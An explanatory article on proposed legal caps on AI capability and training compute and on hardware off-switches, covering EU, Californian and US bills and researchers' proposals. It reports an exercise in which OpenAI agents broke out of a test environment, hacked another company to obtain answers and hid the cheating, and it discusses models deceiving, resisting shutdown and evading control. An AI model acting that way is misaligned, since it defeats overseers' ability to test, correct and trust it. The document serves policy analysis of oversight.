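# Legal limits on how intelligent and connected machines may become, and off-switches built into hardware

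## Where the two ideas come from, and how AI depends on hardware

Two proposals aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. One is a legal limit on how intelligent a machine may become, or on how widely it may connect to other machines. The other is an off-switch built into the hardware, where the software running on it cannot reach it. Both ideas were once topics of popular futurism and are now active policy questions. In the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require a means of shutting models down. Engineers have also designed off-switches for the chips that AI runs on.

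Louis Del Monte, a physicist who had led microelectronics work at IBM and Honeywell, argued for versions of both ideas within about two years. In April 2014 he self-published *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, which Kirkus Reviews found clearly argued and sometimes overstated. Later that year he complained in a Business Insider interview, reprinted in The Journal as *Machines, not humans will be dominant by 2045*, that no legislation governed "how much intelligence a machine can have, how interconnected it can be". He predicted that the "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence overtakes that of all people combined, would come by 2045 at the latest. If there were still no such legislation, he said, machines would replace humans as the top species at some point after that. He did not draft a law or propose a unit for measuring intelligence or interconnection.

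By October 2015 he had a different remedy. *Hard-Wired AI* (Faggella, 2015) reports his plan to build the laws that Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots into solid-state circuits, beginning with the rule that a robot may not harm a human being. The circuits would filter the machine's actions. In an interview with Emerj he described the filter, which his book calls an "Asimov chip", as a decision tree that checks whether each action will harm a person. He said a robot with the chip could shake a person's hand but would never crush it, though he conceded some probability of error. He also wanted international treaties, because some countries might build machines without the chips.

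His case against software rested on an analogy with law. Societies need police because people break laws, and countries keep armies in case treaties fail. He thought rules written in software would restrain an intelligent machine no better. The analogy explains his worry but doesn't show that putting the rules in a circuit would solve the problem. To decide whether an action will hurt someone, a chip has to predict consequences in a messy world, and a wrong prediction is harder to correct when it is built into hardware than when it is in code. A circuit for an off-switch has much less to do, since it only has to stop the machine and people can judge what counts as harm.

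### The Lausanne robots

Del Monte traced his alarm to a 2009 experiment at the Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland. In Emerj's account, the scientists programmed robots to search for food together and switch on a light when they found it. After about 50 generations some robots had stopped cooperating, and by the 200th generation none switched on its light. In the Journal's account, the robots learned to lie, and Del Monte added that they were "also learning self-preservation".

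In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) evolved robots in a computer simulation of a real tracked model. A thousand robots, in groups of ten, drove around square arenas three metres across. Each arena held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for every unit of time near the food and lost one for every unit near the poison. It could also flash a blue light that the others could see. Its "genes" were 33 numbers, initially random, that determined how it turned what it sensed into movement and light. After each generation, the program kept the best-scoring fifth of the robots, then recombined and mutated their genes to produce the next thousand. Each of the 20 separate runs lasted 500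 generations.

Nobody had programmed the robots to cooperate or to announce food. At first they flashed at random, but robots that found the food stayed there, so the flashes clustered around it and revealed its position. Only eight of the ten could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other off, so a robot flashing at the food drew in rivals and risked losing points. The information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell steeply. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to flash near food than near poison.

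Some robots kept lighting up near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up there, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which other robots responded less to the light as it became less informative, so flashing was less of a disadvantage and selection against it weakened.

Del Monte's reading is partly right. A process that rewards a score can produce behaviour that nobody programmed, including concealment, and developers also train today's AI models by rewarding scores. The rest of the reading goes further than the experiment supports. The robots withheld a signal, which falls short of lying, and the experiment could not have revealed self-preservation because nothing in the arena threatened to switch the robots off.

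It did not compare software restraints with hardware ones either, and the closest thing to a restraint in it counts against his conclusion. In a companion experiment, the researchers made the light flash at random half the time and included no gene that could change this. Flashing still attracted competitors to the food. The rule was only simulation code, but it held for all 500 generations because selection could not alter it, and a circuit that selection could not alter would have done no better.

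### Turing's power switch

The idea of controlling a machine by cutting its power is much older. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing (1951) asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. The typescript is in the archive of King's College, Cambridge (AMT/B/5). No recording survives, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004).

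Turing mentioned the switch only in passing, in a remark about humiliation, and proposed no device, so it would be a mistake to call this the first proposal for an AI off-switch, whether or not he meant it ironically. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats the line as irony at the expense of the alarmists of the day, and Turing did go on to compare the danger with that of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. But he was also partly serious, since a few sentences later he called the new danger much closer than that one, "remote but not astronomically remote", and a proper cause of anxiety.

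Elsewhere in the talk, Turing gives a better reason to distrust software than Del Monte's point about lawbreakers. The mathematician Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that a calculating engine can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. Turing agreed that a machine does only what its orders make it do, but he pointed out that the people who give the orders may not know what the consequences will be.

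### Software and hardware controls

The distinction between hardware and software was new at the time. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, recall that operators of the first large electronic computers, the British Colossus (1944) and the American ENIAC (1945), set up each new task by re-routing cables and setting switches, so the program was an arrangement of the hardware. By 1951 most new machines kept their instructions in the same store as their numbers. The physicist Douglas Hartree explained in the same BBC series, which Jones summarises, that such a machine could modify its own instructions in the middle of a calculation. This makes computers very flexible, but it also means that anything that can write to the store can rewrite a restraint kept there as instructions. Modern computers protect parts of their memory, but software usually manages that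 protection.

A *software control* is a restraint that exists as code or as trained behaviour, such as a stop command, a program that monitors another program, or a model's refusal to help with a dangerous request. A *hardware control* works through a physical device, and software on the restrained machine cannot change it. A circuit breaker that a technician throws by hand is a hardware control, but a breaker that can be switched over a network by the computer it feeds is not, even though it is also a physical device. Firmware, the low-level code that controls a device's hardware, is a borderline case because manufacturers can usually update it and an intruder may find a way to do the same.

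### Chips, training and copies

AI models are unusual software because nobody writes out their rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as networks of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, called a *weight*. During *training*, the developer's software feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The Lausanne robots had tiny networks, with 33 weights joining 11 inputs to 3 outputs, while a large language model has many billions of weights. Random mutation and selection set the robots' weights, whereas modern training calculates whether to raise or lower each one.

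Pre-training, the stage that needs the most computation, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of *AI chips*, which are processors that perform vast numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which companies first sold for drawing images. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model to get answers or actions, called *inference*, also needs chips. Reasoning models use considerably more of them because they work through many intermediate steps before answering.

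No single chip could train such a model in a reasonable time, so engineers split the work across a *cluster* of many chips, linked closely enough to work on one model together. The chips constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of the chips. *Interconnect bandwidth* is the amount of data that passes between chips each second. A data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. In a law, Del Monte's word "interconnected" could refer either to the wiring between chips that makes one large model possible, or to the links between a finished AI system and the internet, other systems and machinery.

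Developers and regulators measure *computing power*, or compute, by counting arithmetic operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), which are sums on numbers with a fractional part. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discuss two ways to estimate the total for a training run. An estimate from the hardware multiplies four quantities:

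operations = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved

An estimate from the model needs only its size and the amount of training data, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). For a standard language model the rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token in training. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations.

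By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little under the 10²⁵ above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieving 40% of it, would finish the training in about 26 days. The Commission's guidelines allow compute to be estimated either from the model's size and training data or from the chips and their running time, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. Compute is a practical measure for regulators because, as Erben and colleagues note, a company that rents out chips could potentially check a developer's figure without seeing any trade secrets.

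Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for the model in the example takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who obtains it can copy it as often as they like and run the model on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it. One server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips has more than enough memory, though serving millions of customers takes much more hardware. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them as *open-weight* models for anyone to download, and cannot recall the copies afterward.

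Keeping a model's weights private does not fully contain its capabilities, either. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models. It adds that distillation and methods for spreading training over several sites have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities.

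### Before and after

A legal limit on intelligence or connection is meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system or connecting it, but it can fail if lawmakers set the limit in the wrong place. An off-switch is for a system that is already running, and it works only if somebody notices the trouble, decides to act and still can.

A government can adopt legal limits or hardware off-switches without adopting both. Del Monte came close to favoring only the off-switches. In 2014 he complained that no law limited machine intelligence, but a year later he told Faggella, "I'm not saying we should halt AI or limit intelligence"; he wanted machines to be free to improve, with a built-in restraint. Legislators who doubt that anyone would spot the danger in time to use an off-switch could instead ban systems above a certain level of intelligence and require no switch in those below it.

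The two measures also involve different hardware. To enforce a limit on the largest training runs, a government has to monitor the sites with enough chips for them, which are still relatively few. An off-switch has to reach every machine running a copy of the model, and once the weights are public, nobody has a list of those machines.

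## What "how intelligent" can mean in a law

Inspectors have no unit for measuring a machine's intelligence, so legislators who want to limit it have to regulate something else. They can prohibit specific abilities, set thresholds for the number of operations used in training or the developer's spending, or restrict the data centres where the work happens. Prohibiting abilities addresses people's concerns most directly, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. Operations, spending and data centres are easier to check in advance, but they are only indirect measures of intelligence.

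A law also has to specify what happens when a model reaches the level it sets. If that level is a *threshold*, the developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model or reporting accidents, and may then continue. A *cap* is a level that nobody may exceed. The main laws now in force for the most powerful models set thresholds, while caps exist only in bills and proposals. Del Monte's complaint that no law governs how much intelligence a machine can have is therefore still accurate.

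### Thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act doesn't ban models for their size, but the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model if its abilities or number of users warrant it.

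California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties on developers of large models.

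An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can afford 10²⁶ operations and $100 million buys more computing, so a law that requires both will keep exempting projects that cost less than $100 million, however powerful their models become. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones.

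The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, a bill introduced in September by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, covers systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark for the tests, so a company could legally release a model that had done very badly in them.

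The programme in S. 2938 would have to watch for superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes the systems it would assess as able to work on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. The department would advise Congress on how to prevent or manage such systems, with nationalisation among the options. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since Hawley introduced it.

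### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further and proposed a cap on ability itself. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and published its full text on 23 September, when Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it had no number yet. It later went to committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that begins in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), so any number it has now will soon be obsolete.

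The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system qualifies if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The comparison with humans changed between the announcement and the published text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentioned only systems that "surpass human intelligence".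 By 23 September the sponsors had settled on "exceeds" and "most domains", in a release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

Dropping "match" narrows the ban considerably. AI that matches people across the board is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and another Senate bill, S. 2604, defines AGI in almost exactly those words, according to BillTrack50. The early summary's wording would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. The later wording sets a higher bar, but it is still lower than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it requires only "most domains" and does not mention the best humans.

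### Would the ban cover today's models?

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra met the sponsors' first definition when it was released.

Under the later definition, whether the ban covers a model depends on which humans the model has to outperform, and the sponsors' summary does not specify this. Leading models already write, translate, program and answer exam questions better than a typical adult. If the law compares them with that adult, a court could reasonably find that they exceed human performance in most domains, and the ban would cover products already on sale. They are much more likely to stay legal if the law compares them with the best specialist in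 each field. The choice of domains matters too. A language model would do better on a list of school subjects than on a list of occupations, because much of a job consists of working out what needs doing and keeping at it for months.

Tom's Guide expects that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The sponsors probably intend this, but a criminal statute needs to be clear enough for developers to tell in advance whether a system would be illegal.

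The disempowerment clause is even harder to apply, because no one can directly test whether a model could disempower a government. Evaluators would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as breaking into computers, persuading people or resisting shutdown. The result would also depend on factors outside the model, including what it can connect to and how well its targets defend themselves. The early summary set a lower threshold here too. It counted "undermining" the US government as disempowerment, which a good propaganda tool might be able to do, while the release of 23 September mentions only overthrowing it.

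Another part of the bill could affect today's models sooner. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Models can already deceive. Axios recounts a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment, hacked another company to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. Read strictly, a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover most capable language models, whether or not they are more intelligent than humans. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill's critical target is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without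 human input.

### The pause, the department and the penalties

A ban based on a model's abilities is hard to apply before training, because a developer may not yet know what the model will be able to do. The Sanders and Casar bill deals with this partly by using a compute threshold. Stan reports that it would immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The EU uses the same threshold to trigger paperwork and testing.

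Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms apply to reckless violations, and a company could forfeit its intellectual property and other assets as well as its authorisation to operate.

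Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objected to gambling on the result. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. According to the article, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, did not endorse the ban. It praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

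The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposed the bill on the day it was announced, before the text was public. ITIF (2026) called a ban a "profound mistake" that would give up medical, scientific and economic gains because of risks it considered largely speculative, and argued that China would carry on regardless. The first objection is too broad because the bill would not halt all AI progress. Systems under 10²⁵ operations could keep improving unless they fell under the bans on dangerous abilities. Still, the pause would stop work on the largest systems, which would produce many of the gains ITIF has in mind.

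The point about China is harder to answer. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but American companies would have to stop at once, whether or not anyone else did. Sanders compares the task with the Cold War nuclear treaties, which bound both sides.

### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI has suggested a more direct measure of intelligence than compute. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", in a statement quoted in *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). They also want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal is for shared industry standards, and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) presents it as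 something for the laboratories to agree on, though a legislature could borrow it.

For the scale, OpenAI proposes *perplexity*, alongside other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company regards it as the closest thing to an IQ for models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. An evaluator shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens:

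perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens)

A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would score 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options each time.

Measuring perplexity has advantages over counting operations. A more efficient training method gives a lower perplexity for the same compute, so the score reflects the improvement even though the operation count doesn't change. The developer can also check the score during training and stop at an agreed level.

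But perplexity is a poor guide to how capable a model is compared with people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Even small language models, which are not superintelligent, already predict the next word better than people do. The score also depends on the passage and on how the model divides text into tokens, so a regulator would have to standardise both. It would also have to keep the passage secret, because a model trained on it would score misleadingly well. Later training can make a model much better at programming or planning without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A legal cap would also give developers a reason to make their models score badly. A developer who wanted a strong coding model could leave the kind of prose the regulator tests out of the training data.

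OpenAI's own criteria for passing the first threshold rely instead on *monitorability*, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman described the whole proposal as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

### Caps on compute

Two proposals from 2025 would put permanent or long-lasting caps on training compute, and their figures are a thousandfold apart.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, set out the higher one in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to prevent systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, while allowing powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ operations per second. The speed cap matters because a finished model can do more if it runs faster or in more copies, and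 a training limit restricts neither. Reaching the speed cap would take 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would cap training runs at only 10²⁴ operations. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban larger runs, as well as further training of an existing model using more than 10²³ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be allowed under monitoring. The coalition would also track the production and sale of AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI applications.

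Aguirre's cap leaves room above the models of early 2025, while the institute's is well below them. The institute set its cap low because developers keep learning to do more with less computing, so a cap at the present frontier could soon be high enough to allow superintelligence. The drawback is that the lower cap would ban training anything like today's leading models, including many that have done no great harm.

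A cap this low would be easy to evade if people could assemble chips in secret, so the draft also requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a facility open to monitoring. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a single hidden cluster of that size could therefore do a small training run unnoticed, but could not get near the cap in a useful time.

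The institute believes the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. It concedes that they lack the political will to do so, and that advances in AI could weaken the agreement.

### One model against every line

We can use the rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per weight per token, to estimate where a particular model would fall relative to each legal threshold. Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, also called parameters. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, so each token passes through only some of the network. Phillips puts the active part at 55 billion weights per token. Only those weights count in the calculation, so each token of training text takes about 6 × 55 billion, or 330 billion, operations. Dividing each threshold by that number gives the amount of text on which a developer could train a model like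 Ergo before crossing it.

| Operations | Where the line comes from | What happens above it | Training text for a model like Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft international agreement | Monitoring | 30 billion tokens |
| 10²⁴ | Draft international agreement | Ban | 3 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra duties | 30 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁵ | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, then a federal charter | 30 trillion tokens |
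| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Publication and reporting | 300 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁶ | S. 2938 | Compulsory testing | 300 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | Ban | 3,000 trillion tokens |

If the model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model, the total would be 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft agreement would have forbidden the run, while the EU's extra duties, the American pause and California's reporting rules would not have applied. Someone who mistakenly put all 1.1 trillion weights into the formula would get 1.3 × 10²⁶ and conclude that the model had exceeded every threshold except Aguirre's.

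GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The draft agreement would have allowed it under monitoring. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion weights, all of them active at once, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European line and below the Californian one. A model of Ergo's design from two years later could be exempt from duties that would apply to Llama 3.1, only because it uses a smaller part of its network at a time.

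The formula covers only the main stage of training. Developers now also have models attempt problems many times and adjust the weights according to the results, and each attempt adds operations. SB 53 counts those operations too, so a run that seems well under 10²⁶ based on its training text could still exceed that threshold.

### Limits on data centres

Sanders had already introduced a bill to halt data centre construction, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, in March 2026. He announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws that expressly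 end the moratorium, require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect electricity customers, the environment and local communities.

A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that use a great deal of power. This second test depends only on equipment, so it would also cover a large supercomputer used for weather forecasting.

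A 20-megawatt site can power about 13,000 chips if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. With chips like the H100 running at 40% of their peak speed, the site would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks and 10²⁶ in about seven months. Newer chips would be faster.

The moratorium would restrict the growth of total computing capacity, but it would not cap any single model. Companies could go on training in their existing data centres, many of them far larger than 20 megawatts, and could devote more of that capacity to one run. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects that Sanders ignores the cost of the stagnation this would bring, since AI companies make money by offering customers something worth more than its price. That objection is especially strong if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, because a freeze on construction would restrict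 ordinary services, such as a hospital's transcription software, as much as a laboratory's largest training run.

To address the worry that the work would move abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without similar laws. Those laws would have to be comparable to the ones Congress must pass to lift the moratorium, so other countries would need protections that the United States has not yet enacted.

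## Whether limiting computing power limits intelligence

A cap on training compute limits intelligence only if models trained with less compute are less capable. At any one time that is mostly true. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year.

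### What more compute buys

To measure the effect of compute, researchers need a scale of capability that works for both old and new models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, cover too narrow a range. Old models fail every question on a hard one, and new models get nearly everything right on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a longer scale by combining 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each score follows a formula:

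score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α determines how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores, which lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65 at its high-effort setting.

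Ho and colleagues then looked at models that differed in compute and little else. Meta trained each generation of its early Llama models in several sizes, using the same methods and data. Within a generation, capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the number of training operations, k is the return on extra compute, and b reflects how good the methods are. Across three generations of four models each, k averaged 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's capability, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A developer who has to stop at 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁶, a hundredfold reduction, gives up about 0.77. This is a good case for a cap as long as b stays constant.

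### How quickly methods improve

The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance can fall as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how many operations later methods needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times fewer, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*. It lets a developer do more with the number of operations a cap allows, whereas better chips, which also arrived over this period, only make those operations cheaper.

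Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to general capability. Once they had k, they could work out b for each model from its capability and its training compute. Among the models that led the field when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. When b rises, a developer can reach the same C with a smaller F, and the saving each year is:

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in about 2.6 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 6). Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, developers could after that time legally build a system with capabilities that first required 10²⁶ operations.

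Individual models can beat the average. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months after Meta released Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb for training compute. Llama 3.1 took more than ten times as many, but DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it on most benchmarks.

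A cap would still slow progress. The leading models have gained about 0.55 a year on Ho and colleagues' scale from more compute and better methods together. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 a year. On these figures, freezing the size of training runs would cut the pace by a little under half.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because k is. The three Llama generations give savings of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year, so the cap could last anywhere from 1.5 to 3.3 years instead of 2.6. Statistical error widens the range of yearly savings to between a factor of one and a factor of fifty. The cap would last 14 months at a factor of fifty and indefinitely at a factor of one, which would mean that methods were not improving.

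Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, because the compute for the final training run understates the total used to produce them. They assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale, since they had too little data to test this. If the improvements mostly help very large runs, which they consider possible, a cap as low as 10²⁴ would remain effective for longer than calculated.

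### The Claude figures

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The models below that figure include some that advanced the frontier. The count includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, so some of the leading models of 2026 used less than three times as much compute as a model that is now far behind them.

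The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. One person replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute, so the disclosure doesn't mean that compute has stopped mattering for the largest models.

Some of the most capable models in the world fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53, which exposes a gap in the law. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that such a threshold could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

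### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also stay under a cap by training a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one whose training exceeded the cap, a method called distillation. Suppose the smaller model has 20 billion weights and trains on a trillion tokens of these answers. That takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, well within a cap of 10²⁴. This count excludes the operations used to train the stronger model.

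Many existing AI applications run on models that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft agreement would let people keep using these applications, so developers could still copy the models by training others on their answers. There would be no stronger models to copy if every country had adopted the cap before anyone exceeded it. A copy usually remains weaker than the original, though, so distillation spreads existing abilities more than it creates new ones.

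ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Banning distillation would remove only part of the benefit of following, because Chinese companies also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work and train on the same specialised data.

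Small machines also gain new AI abilities quickly. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier models.

### Spending more compute on answers

A cap on training doesn't restrict how long people let the finished model reason about a hard problem, or how many copies they run to pick the best answer. Anthony Aguirre's separate limit of 10²⁰ operations per second on a running system would restrict both, but it is high. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight per token, so a model like Amazon's Ergo, with 55 billion active weights, needs 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At Aguirre's limit, it could produce roughly 900 million tokens a second, enough for nine million copies each writing 100 tokens a second.

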